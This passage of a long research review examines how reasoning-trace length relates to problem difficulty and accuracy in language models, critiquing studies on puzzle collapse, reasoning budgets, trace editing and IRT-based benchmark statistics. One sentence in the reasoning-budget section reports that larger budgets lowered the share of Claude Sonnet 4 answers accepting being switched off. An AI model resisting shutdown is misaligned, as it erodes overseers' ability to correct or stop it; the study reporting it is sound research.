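Success rates did not fall steadily as the puzzles grew. With the same procedure, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs with 12 checkers on each side and 76% with 13, while a large Qwen3 model solved it in 84% of runs with 14, 96% with 15 and 60% with 16. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so chance may explain part of the unevenness.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine kinds of puzzle, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle.

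Utsho and colleagues reason that a model that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching should collapse. The Hanoi calculation contradicts this, since a model that follows the algorithm with 99.9% reliability also collapses. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point. They also did not raise the token limit for larger puzzles, so some failures could again be unfinished answers.

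Stronger models have replaced most of the models tested in both 2026 studies, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed no longer show the limits of what AI can do. Inferring poor reasoning from a collapse in accuracy is still a problem, because any error rate per step above zero produces a collapse if the answer is long enough.

### Trace length near and far from the training data

Puzzles can also test whether a model writes more when a problem requires more computation. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch, which gave them full control over the training data. They used 500,000 mazes, each with a log of how A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solved it, and measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needed.

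On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its trace length broadly followed the work A* required. On mazes from a generator with a different structure, that relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. The relationship between length and computation disappeared on unfamiliar mazes, which supports the view that length is an unreliable measure of work. Their claim that the match on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall is harder to defend, because the test mazes were new and the model may have learned a version of A* that works only on mazes of that kind. Nearly all the traces on the empty grids were failures,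 so their length may show how the model fails rather than how it responds to easy problems.

The experiment used a 380-million-parameter model trained to imitate a search log, and large reasoning models learn differently. Still, it identifies unfamiliarity as a confounder that experiments on puzzle size rarely control. Bigger puzzles are often less familiar as well as longer, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have failed at River Crossing because few examples of it exist online. Unfamiliarity could also contribute to the drop in token use near the collapse.

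### The "laws of reasoning"

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose two rules for an ideal reasoning model. If κ is the smallest number of steps that solves a problem, the model's average token use should be close to ακ and its accuracy should be e^(−λκ), where α and λ are constants for that model. The accuracy rule is the Hanoi calculation in another form. Together, the rules imply that

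log(accuracy) = −(λ/α) × tokens.

Length would then predict accuracy perfectly across problems, purely because both depend on the number of steps.

The number of steps is hard to measure for most problems, so Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of the rules. One is that token use should rise with the number of steps. They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, and made 30 versions of each by repeating an operation from 1 to 30 times. For ten reasoning models, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and average token use was between 0.875 and 0.995. The weakest, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, was an exception in some subjects, and on language questions its token use tended to fall as the steps increased, with a correlation of −0.35.

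These correlations are high partly because the researchers averaged over the 40 questions before calculating them. If the correlation within each question were 0.5, with independent noise, averaging over 40 questions would raise it to about 0.96. The results show that models write more on longer problems on average, but the length of a single response may be a poor guide to the number of steps in the question.

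The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the same questions asked separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 250 pairs of MATH-500 questions. The total gap between actual and expected token use was 32% to 53% of the expected total, depending on the model. Some of this gap must be due to chance, since they drew only eight answers per question, and a limit of 20,480 tokens could have cut off the combined answers more often. But the gaps are large enough to cast doubt on adding up token counts as if each part of a problem took a fixed number of tokens.

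In the most striking example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on one that asked it to sum and then square. It was also 12.5% less accurate on the squaring question, even though the other question required squaring as well. If each question was sampled eight times, as in the main tests, the accuracy difference amounts to one answer and may mean little. The token difference shows that more work does not always produce a longer trace, but a single set of questions cannot show how common such reversals are.

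Zhang and colleagues also trained models on correct traces whose lengths were nearly additive. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.5% to 59.5%, while training on randomly chosen correct traces from the same source raised it to 57.5%. The source of the traces therefore does not explain the whole improvement. But selecting for additive lengths may also have changed how long or how clear the traces were, so the comparison does not show that the additive lengths caused the other two percentage points.

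## Experiments that change the reasoning and keep the problem fixed

Comparing repeated attempts at one problem holds its difficulty constant but does not separate the effect of a long trace from the effect of an early mistake. An experimenter can separate them by setting the length, or some other feature of the reasoning, regardless of how the attempt is going. If accuracy then differs between conditions, that change caused the difference.

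However, that change usually affects more than one thing.

| What the researchers change | What else may change |
|---|---|
| The text around the problem | How well the model reads the problem |
| The amount of reasoning they ask for | The wording of the prompt |
| The point where the trace stops | Whether the model is ready to answer |
| The content of the trace | Which traces qualify for editing |
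| The training data | The amount and variety of training text |
| The difficulty the model is told or represents | How the model approaches the problem |

### Irrelevant text before the problem

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in a chat, and as one of two problems in a single request. The table shows the effect of the Shakespeare passage for the 400 Olympiad problems in IMOAnswerBench.

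| | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare | Change in tokens | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |

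Most of the shortening came from less checking. In Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the part after it by 36%. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this directly, the researchers took traces written with that text in the prompt, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite the ending with and without it. The model finished within 64 tokens in 21% of traces when the prompt had no irrelevant text and in 46% when it had 16,000 tokens of it, and "wait" appeared half as often in the second case. The reasoning up to the deleted ending was identical, so the irrelevant text itself made the model stop sooner.

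For two models, Rodionov and colleagues also ran 30 of the problems 50 times in each condition. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, with difficulty measured by accuracy without the added text. If they used the same runs to sort the problems and to measure the drop, chance would make the drop on harder problems look smaller, because problems with unusually low accuracy in those runs would tend to have higher accuracy in new ones. The pattern resembles the finding in *To Think or Not to Think* that length matters most on partly solvable questions.

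Three of the study's results suggest that the added text affected accuracy in ways other than by shortening the reasoning, so the study does not establish that shorter reasoning caused the lower accuracy.

- When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to check everything again to the end of the shortened traces, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed. For Qwen3.5-27B, removing the text made a difference of only about three problems in 400.
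- A prompt asking for maximum effort raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy after Shakespeare by 2.7 points, although its traces got slightly shorter. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 14% more and lost 2.2 points.
- Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text restored most of its trace length. Across three conditions, added text had shortened its traces by an average of 34% before the tuning and shortened them by 6% afterwards. The average loss of accuracy hardly changed, from 3.6 points to 3.4.

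Length therefore seems to explain only a small part of the loss, at least for Olmo. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found other ways that presentation can reduce performance. They tested five open-weight models on generated problems and changed only how the prompt presented them. Extra material reduced performance most when it resembled what the model needed, for example by suggesting a competing rule. Scrambling the order of statements across several word problems lowered accuracy on the target problem from 89.5% to 55.1% without adding any information. A scrambled problem may not count as the same problem, though, since the model has to reassemble it first.

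### Reasoning budgets and the confusion objection

A more direct way to change length is to request more or less reasoning, for example by choosing between o3-mini's medium and high effort settings. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning might make answers worse. In one, the model reads about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and has to say how many objects there are, which is always two.

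They varied length in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt set a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and they averaged accuracy over all questions at each budget. In the natural version, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy between ranks.

One objection is that a model may become confused on a particular attempt, and that the confusion makes the attempt both long and wrong. This is a serious problem for the natural version. Suppose that 20% of attempts at a question become confused, that confused attempts are always longer than the others, and that they are right 30% of the time while the others are always right. Among five attempts, the longest is a confused one with probability

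1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

so the longest attempts are right only 53% of the time, while the shortest are right almost every time. Accuracy would fall by almost half from the shortest rank to the longest even if length had no effect at all.

The objection is much weaker against the controlled version. The researchers chose the budget before the model began, and every attempt counts towards the average for its budget, whatever its length. In the example, accuracy would be 86% at every budget. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task with irrelevant statistics fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as the budget grew, which is good evidence that asking for more reasoning caused errors.

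Many of the most striking declines appeared only in the natural version. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but did not fall this way as the budget grew. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined steadily from its shortest attempts to its longest, but rose, fell and recovered as the budget grew. Confusion could explain these differences, but requested budgets also changed actual length only modestly, and the smaller variation in length could explain them too.

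Gema and colleagues also have evidence about how extra reasoning does harm. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without examples, larger budgets made its predictions depend less on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students' grades largely prevented this. Budgets can also affect answers to questions that have no right answer. As the budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%.

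The tasks were designed to expose such failures, and accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The controlled version also changes more than length, because its prompts used phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", and a budget of zero switched off the reasoning mode in some models.

Other researchers have changed length by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it writes. *ThinkEdit* (2025) reports that steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every model tested. Steering towards longer reasoning helped the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, but not clearly on another benchmark. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering models towards higher confidence shortened their responses by 8% to 20%, and Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME fell from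 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens avoided most of the accuracy loss but saved fewer tokens.

Forcing a model to write less can make it less accurate, even though its shorter attempts at a problem are often better. Steering may affect more than length, so the drop in accuracy could also come from the higher confidence or from disrupted reasoning.

### Stopping a trace early

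In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied how accuracy changes along a reasoning trace. They gave five open-weight models questions from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They then cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately. All three researchers who did the Omni-MATH study of o1-mini and o3-mini also worked on this one.

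Accuracy was 18 to 33 percentage points higher with the full trace than with no trace. A control condition replaced the trace with other text of the same length to check that the gain came from the trace's content.

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy from no trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Its tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
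| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

More text helps only if it is about the question. One model, Qwen3-8B, became less accurate over the last tenth of its traces because of a formatting command rather than its reasoning. It often wrote this command near the end, which pushed it towards answering "A".

Across questions, longer traces were correct less often. Ballon and colleagues suggest that long traces are mostly a reaction to difficulty, though they acknowledge that they could not control for difficulty in that comparison. The cutting experiment gives their view some support, because if length itself usually caused errors, accuracy should fall as the model is given more of its trace. But the experiment does not show whether a long trace reflects a hard question or a confused attempt. It also does not show how accurate a model would be if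 it kept its reasoning short from the start, since a trace cut in half may stop in the middle of a calculation.

On 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions, models answered correctly with no reasoning trace but incorrectly with the full one. The researchers suggest that long reasoning sometimes misleads models on harder questions, but lucky guesses could produce similar figures. The models got 27% to 51% of GPQA Diamond questions wrong with the full trace. If they had guessed among four options on those questions when they had no trace, they would have got a quarter of them right, or 7% to 13% of all questions. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so guessing would account for only about 2% to 4% of its questions. The number of options could therefore explain most of the difference between the two tests.

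In another experiment, other models, usually stronger ones, continued partial traces that had led the first model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, they reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when given the first fifth of the trace, but in only 25% to 50% when given the first four fifths. Longer flawed traces may be harder to recover from, but the questions at the four-fifths mark are probably harder too, because a question counts there only if the first model was still wrong at that point.

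### Cutting failed branches out of wrong traces

A similar selection effect complicates the best-known editing experiment. Feng and colleagues found that traces with a smaller share of failed steps were more often correct, and tested whether the failed steps cause the errors. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B on HARP problems, and located the first and last failed branch in each. They had the model continue eight times from each of three starting points. One kept the trace up to the end of the failed branch, one stopped just before the branch, and one replaced the branch with a short summary.

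| Share of continuations that were right | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches harm performance by biasing the reasoning that follows. The gains are real for these traces, because they come from new continuations on the same problems. But the researchers edited only traces that had ended in wrong answers, and removing a branch means going back to an earlier point in such a trace. That would usually help whether or not failed branches do harm in general.

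To see why, let *V* be the chance of success at some point in a trace, meaning the share of new continuations from that point that would be right. If the model always samples in the same way, then

*V* now = average of *V* over all possible next steps.

*V* therefore stays level on average over all traces. Among traces that end wrong, it must fall on average because it ends at zero.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and, partway through, each has a 50% chance of ending correctly. The next stretch of reasoning goes well in half of them, raising the chance to 80%, and badly in the other half, lowering it to 20%. The average is still 50%, so the stretch does no harm overall. Of the 50 attempts that end wrong, 10 come from the group where it went well and 40 from the group where it went badly.

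| | Chance before the stretch | Chance after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts that end wrong | 50% | 32% |
| 50 attempts that end right | 50% | 68% |
| All 100 attempts | 50% | 50% |

An experimenter who removed the stretch only from wrong attempts would see accuracy rise from 32% to 50%. Removing it from right attempts would lower accuracy from 68% to 50%.

Removing failed branches from correct traces as well would show whether the branches do harm overall. If accuracy still rose across a mix of correct and incorrect traces that matched the model's normal output, Feng and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger. If losses in the correct traces cancelled gains in the incorrect ones, the branches would be harmless on average, perhaps because ruling out a bad approach often helps. Another useful control would be to remove passages that contain no failed branch from incorrect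 traces.

The existing results partly provide that control. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 20.9% just after the first failed branch and 23.8% just before the last. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 28.1% and 27.3%. The chance of success therefore seems to fall within the failed branches rather than between them. Traces with only one failed branch make this comparison less clear, because their first and last failed branches are the same. A drop within failed branches also follows partly from the definition, since a branch counts as failed only once the model has abandoned it. Removing a failed branch lets the model retry a step that went badly.

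Comparing the summaries with the full branches is a fairer test of whether a branch's text does harm, because both show that the approach failed. Models did much better with a summary than with the full branch in three of the four comparisons, but only 1.5 points better in the fourth, which used GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch. This supports the idea that a long failed attempt can mislead a model, although a summary may also leave out specific mistakes that were unusually common in these wrong traces.

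Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct traces instead of removing failed branches. They changed one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a model without reasoning training, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on the harder tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

The type of edit explains little of this difference, since changing numbers led to wrong answers about 16 times as often on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K. Some continuations on hard tasks might have gone wrong without an edit, which would exaggerate the contrast. The results still suggest that difficulty can change how much a bad step matters, so an effect measured on hard problems may not apply to easy ones. Errors also had less effect on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which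 more often ignored or corrected them.

### Training on long or difficult problems

Researchers can also change the problems a model learns from and test it on a fixed benchmark. Developers often train reasoning models on hard problems, whose example solutions also tend to be long. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of the two matters by building training sets with similar solution lengths but different difficulty. For example, they joined two easy problems to match the solution length of one hard problem.

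The two kinds of training gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% whether it was trained on pairs of easy problems or single hard ones. In another comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on easier multi-part problems and 10% after training on difficult ones. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap is one problem, and the test could easily fail to detect a real difference of several points. Pairing problems also gives the model twice as many problems to learn from, which might make up for their being easier.

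Shen and colleagues then kept the difficulty label the same and varied the length of the training traces from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%. But each training set had 300 examples, so the longest traces also provided about eight times as much text as the shortest. Because they sorted existing problems by trace length, the problems with long traces may also have been harder than others with the same label. The first experiment is less affected by both weaknesses, but its result is too imprecise to show that difficulty doesn't matter.

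The training also changed reasoning style. In the model trained on the shortest traces, "but" and "wait" made up nearly 9% of the words in wrong answers, compared with about 2% in right answers. In the model trained on the longest traces, they made up about 2% of the words in both right and wrong answers. Frequent use of these words can therefore be a sign of failure in one model and not in another, even when both have the same base model and take the same test.

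### Telling a model how hard a problem is

A direct test of perceived difficulty would give a model the same problem many times, described as easy in some prompts and hard in others, and compare the length, style and accuracy of the responses. There appears to be very little published evidence of this kind, and the closest studies each test something slightly different.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that works with images and text. In the second stage of training, they added a hint to the prompts that the problem belonged to a hard set, along with the range of accuracy on it. Responses became longer during training, but across five pairs of training runs with and without the hint, average accuracy on five benchmarks changed by between −0.3 and +0.5 points, with a mean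 change close to zero. All the problems with hints were fairly hard, so the study does not show what a false label would do. *Think How to Think* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to think quickly if it finds the problem easy and otherwise to take its time, so the model judges the difficulty itself.

Gema and colleagues made trivial questions look hard. One question resembles the birthday paradox. It gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. When irrelevant statements were added to make the paradox harder to recognise, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3. Making an easy problem look hard can therefore cause errors, although the familiar wording may matter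 more than the apparent difficulty.

In tests on MATH-500, Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with their linear probe for human difficulty, changing the model's internal representation of difficulty but not the prompt. Steering towards "easy" shortened the output and raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. At least part of the improvement came from stopping the model from repeating a single word until it reached its length limit. The model also wrote more code when steered towards "easy". The experiment used one small model, so it is weak evidence that representing a problem as easy improves a model's reasoning.

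## Statistical models that separate the problem from the model

A model's benchmark score depends on its accuracy at each difficulty level and on the share of problems at each level. Model A in the worked example solves 95% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while Model D, also invented, solves 90% and 50%. Either model can score higher, depending on the mix of problems.

| Share of problems that are easy | Model A's score | Model D's score |
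|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

An evaluator can report accuracy separately for each difficulty level, or average the levels in proportions that match the intended use. The choice of model depends on that use, which a statistical method cannot determine. Someone whose questions are nearly all easy should prefer Model A.

Reweighting is also less precise when a benchmark has few problems at a heavily weighted difficulty level. With 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, Model D's ordinary score has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. If the evaluator reweights to an even split, the 10 hard problems carry half the weight and the standard error rises to 8.1 points.

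### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

Sun and colleagues extend this idea from two levels to a continuous scale, on which 0 is the easiest problem in a benchmark and 1 the hardest. They compare the benchmark's mix of difficulties with a target mix, the one the evaluator actually cares about, and prove that

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target mix| ≤ *L* × *W*.

Each gap is the difference between two models' scores. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that problems would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If one model leads on the target mix by more than *L* × *W*, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

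Models A and D illustrate the bound, with easy problems placed at difficulty 0.25 and hard ones at 0.75. Model D is 5 points behind model A on the easy problems and 20 points ahead on the hard ones, so if the gap changes steadily with difficulty, *L* is 50 points per unit. Changing a benchmark from 90% easy problems to 50% moves 40% of the problems by 0.5, so *W* is 0.2. The bound on the distortion is therefore 10 points, which is exactly how much the gap changes, from −2.5 to +7.5.

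Sun and colleagues measured how far 25 benchmarks are from a uniform target, in which problems are spread evenly over the difficulty scale. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten of them, including MATH-500 (0.164) and ScienceQA, which had the largest distance (0.178). These distances don't show that any published ranking is wrong, because *L* depends on the models being compared. If one model leads by the same amount at every difficulty, *L* is zero and no mix of difficulties can distort the comparison.

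Sun and colleagues used the Rasch model to place problems on the scale, but fitting it does not itself correct for the mix of difficulty levels. When every model attempts the same problems, the Rasch model ranks the models by total score, so Models A and D would still swap places as the mix changed. The Rasch model also assumes that a model with more ability has a better chance of solving each problem. Models A and D violate this assumption because each is better than the other at one difficulty level.

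Sun and colleagues checked how often a model with a higher overall score did worse on a single problem than a model with a lower one. This happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME 2024 and 26% on the medical test MedQA. Many of these reversals could be chance, because most of the benchmarks had only four or eight attempts per problem.

### Gaps in AIME

A benchmark can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty that contain no problems. On AIME 2024, the largest gap covers 17.9% of the difficulty scale and the five largest together cover 50.2%. The figures for AIME 2025 are 15.8% and 49.2%. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, however many attempts the evaluator samples.

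AIME has large gaps mostly because it has few problems. If 30 problems were spread uniformly at random along the difficulty scale, with the easiest and hardest fixed at the ends, the largest gap would average about 14% of the scale and the five largest together about 46%. ScienceQA's largest gap is only 4.5% of the scale, but that is 18.8 times what Sun and colleagues found for the same number of problems spread at random, so its problems must be clustered.

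The proof's worst case is also unlikely in practice. A model that gets much better at problems in one narrow band of difficulty will usually get somewhat better at slightly easier and harder ones, and AIME has problems on both sides of its gaps. The practical limitation is that, with 30 problems, each one moves the score by 3.3 points, so small improvements are hard to distinguish from chance.

To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing problems to a chosen difficulty, then measured the difficulty of the rewritten problems with their 12 reference models. Adding three of these problems to each benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

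### Why an even spread depends on the scale

Sun and colleagues justify the uniform target with a second proof. If an evaluator knows the average gap between two models over the whole difficulty scale but not where the gap arises, the uniform mix is the only one guaranteed to reproduce that average. Any other mix gives extra weight to some difficulties, and the gap might be small at those difficulties.

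However, problems that are evenly spread on one scale can be bunched on another. For example, equal steps on the Rasch scale are not equal steps in pass rate, and the data don't determine which of the two is right for this purpose. The proof applies to whichever scale the evaluator has already chosen.

Another weakness is that Sun and colleagues set the ends of the scale at each benchmark's easiest and hardest problems. If a large benchmark's problems are spread perfectly evenly in difficulty, adding one problem hard enough to make the range 50% longer leaves all the others in the lower two thirds of the scale. The distance from uniform then rises from almost zero to 0.167, which is higher than the distance for 24 of the 25 benchmarks. The extreme problems are also the hardest to place, because the position of a problem that no model solves depends on the researchers' prior, an assumption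 that difficulties follow a bell curve around zero.

Each benchmark's difficulty scale has its own endpoints, so a difficulty of 0.5 on MATH-500 does not mean the same thing as 0.5 on AIME. Two benchmarks could each be perfectly uniform on its own scale and still rank the same models differently.

Sun and colleagues tested the uniform target by removing problems from eight mathematics benchmarks until the difficulty of each benchmark's problems was more evenly spread. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of problems at random gave 0.895. Three fifths of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The result suggests that a more even spread can help when a benchmark is out of line with others,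 but agreement with other benchmarks doesn't show that a ranking is accurate for a particular use. An evaluator who has a sample of users' problems would do better to base the target on that sample.

### Paired comparisons on shared problems

When two models attempt the same problems, the evaluator can compare them problem by problem. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends basing statistical tests on these paired differences instead of on the two overall scores. For *n* problems, the standard error of the difference is

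√[(Var(A) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(A, D)) / *n*],

where Var is the variance of a model's results across problems and Cov is the covariance between the two models' results. Difficulty makes the covariance positive, because both models tend to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and so treats variation in difficulty as uncertainty about which model is better.

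On 100 easy and 100 hard problems, Model D leads Model A by 7.5 points. The table shows the standard error of that lead, assuming problems within each level are equally hard.

| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 4.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Average of many attempts per problem | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

Pairing helps only a little with single attempts, because most of the noise is chance variation in each answer. Averaging repeated attempts removes that noise, and pairing then removes most of what remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, combining the two can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

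Leaderboards involve many comparisons at once, which makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and corrected for the number of tests. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

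Pairing also works for token use. An evaluator can take the logarithm of the ratio of two models' token counts on each problem and average it over all problems, including failures. In the earlier example, Model B wrote 20% less than Model A on every problem, but its correct answers were longer on average. The paired average corresponds to exactly 20% fewer tokens for Model B.

Pairing does not remove the effect of the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems. Model D's 7.5-point lead applies only to an even split, however precisely the evaluator measures that lead.

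### A joint model of accuracy and length

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, combine accuracy and trace length in one statistical model. They adapted it from educational testing, where researchers use response times alongside answers. The first equation is a version of IRT:

P(model *i* solves problem *j*) = Φ(*aⱼ*θ*ᵢ* + *bⱼ*).

Here θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A higher *bⱼ* means an easier problem, and *aⱼ* measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If *aⱼ* is 1 and *bⱼ* is −1, a model succeeds 16% of the time if its ability is 0, 50% if it is 1 and 84% if it is 2.

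The second equation describes the length *Tᵢⱼ* of the trace in tokens:

log *Tᵢⱼ* = ω*ⱼ* − φ*ⱼ*τ*ᵢ* + noise.

The reasoning demand ω*ⱼ* sets the usual length of traces on the problem. The speed τ*ᵢ* describes how briefly the model tends to write, and φ*ⱼ* is how strongly speed affects length on that problem. If the usual length is 4,000 tokens and φ*ⱼ* is 0.5, a model with speed −1 would typically write about 6,600 tokens and one with speed +1 about 2,400.

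The statistical model gives each problem its own ease and reasoning demand, so long traces on hard problems do not count as slowness in the reasoning model. This separates problem difficulty from the reasoning model's tendencies, much as problem fixed effects do.

The last part links the two traits. Ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation ρ across models. If ρ is negative, abler models tend to write more, so the length of a model's traces helps to predict its ability. The precision of an ability estimate, which is one divided by its variance, is approximately

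1 / (1 − ρ²) + information from the answers.

The first term is 1 with no correlation and 2.78 with a correlation of −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in their main simulations. One answer adds at most 0.64 when *aⱼ* is 1, so knowing how much a model writes is about as informative as its answers to three well-chosen problems. That gain is useful on AIME, which has 30 problems, but small on MATH-500, which has 500.

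### What the joint model found

Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used two prompts with each model and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker. After removing those that solved no problems, they had 138. The correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative on all four benchmarks and strongest on the harder ones. They conclude that models with stronger mathematical reasoning write longer traces.

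Xu and colleagues' sample mixes reasoning models such as QwQ-32B with ordinary ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-2, so training could cause both long traces and high ability. The same kind of mixture produced most of the correlation between tokens and scores in Kuleshov and colleagues' Russian benchmark. Fitting the joint model to reasoning models alone would show how much of Xu and colleagues' correlation remains.

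This result is compatible with the finding that, among attempts at the same problem, longer ones are more often wrong, because the two findings concern different comparisons. For example, an ordinary model and a reasoning model might each make 100 attempts at the same problem.

| | Right attempts | Mean tokens when right | Mean tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20 | 900 | 1,025 |
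| Reasoning model | 70 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Both together | 90 | 5,644 | 3,745 |

For each model, incorrect attempts are longer than correct ones. But the reasoning model writes much more and succeeds more often, so correct attempts are longer when attempts from both models are pooled. Training can increase both how much a model writes and how often it succeeds, even though a mistake within an attempt makes that attempt longer and less likely to succeed.

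The joint model has no term for the second effect. It assumes that once ability, speed and the problem are known, trace length and correctness are unrelated. Wrong turns break this assumption. A long failed trace lowers the reasoning model's estimated speed, which perversely raises its estimated ability when ρ is negative. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models write long, mistaken traces on hard problems, and suggest letting the distribution of length differ between right and wrong answers.

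Padding has the same effect. Suppose a model doubled the length of every trace and got the same answers right. With a φ of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.8, its expected ability before any answers are considered would rise by 1.1 standard deviations. The same change would lower the model's score on OckBench. An evaluator who wants to know only how often a model succeeds should neither reward nor penalize length.

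*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) proposes a similar equation for reasoning tokens but interprets it differently. It replaces speed with a model's propensity to deliberate and adds terms for settings such as the decoding method. Jo and Wilson treat trace length as reflecting the system's policies and resource limits as well as the problem. Trace length can therefore help in studying the trade-off between tokens and accuracy without being a sign of ability.

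### Changes in ranking

On AIME 2025, adding length changed the order of two closely matched models.

| | Problems solved, of 30 | Mean tokens | Order by IRT | Order by joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | First | Second |
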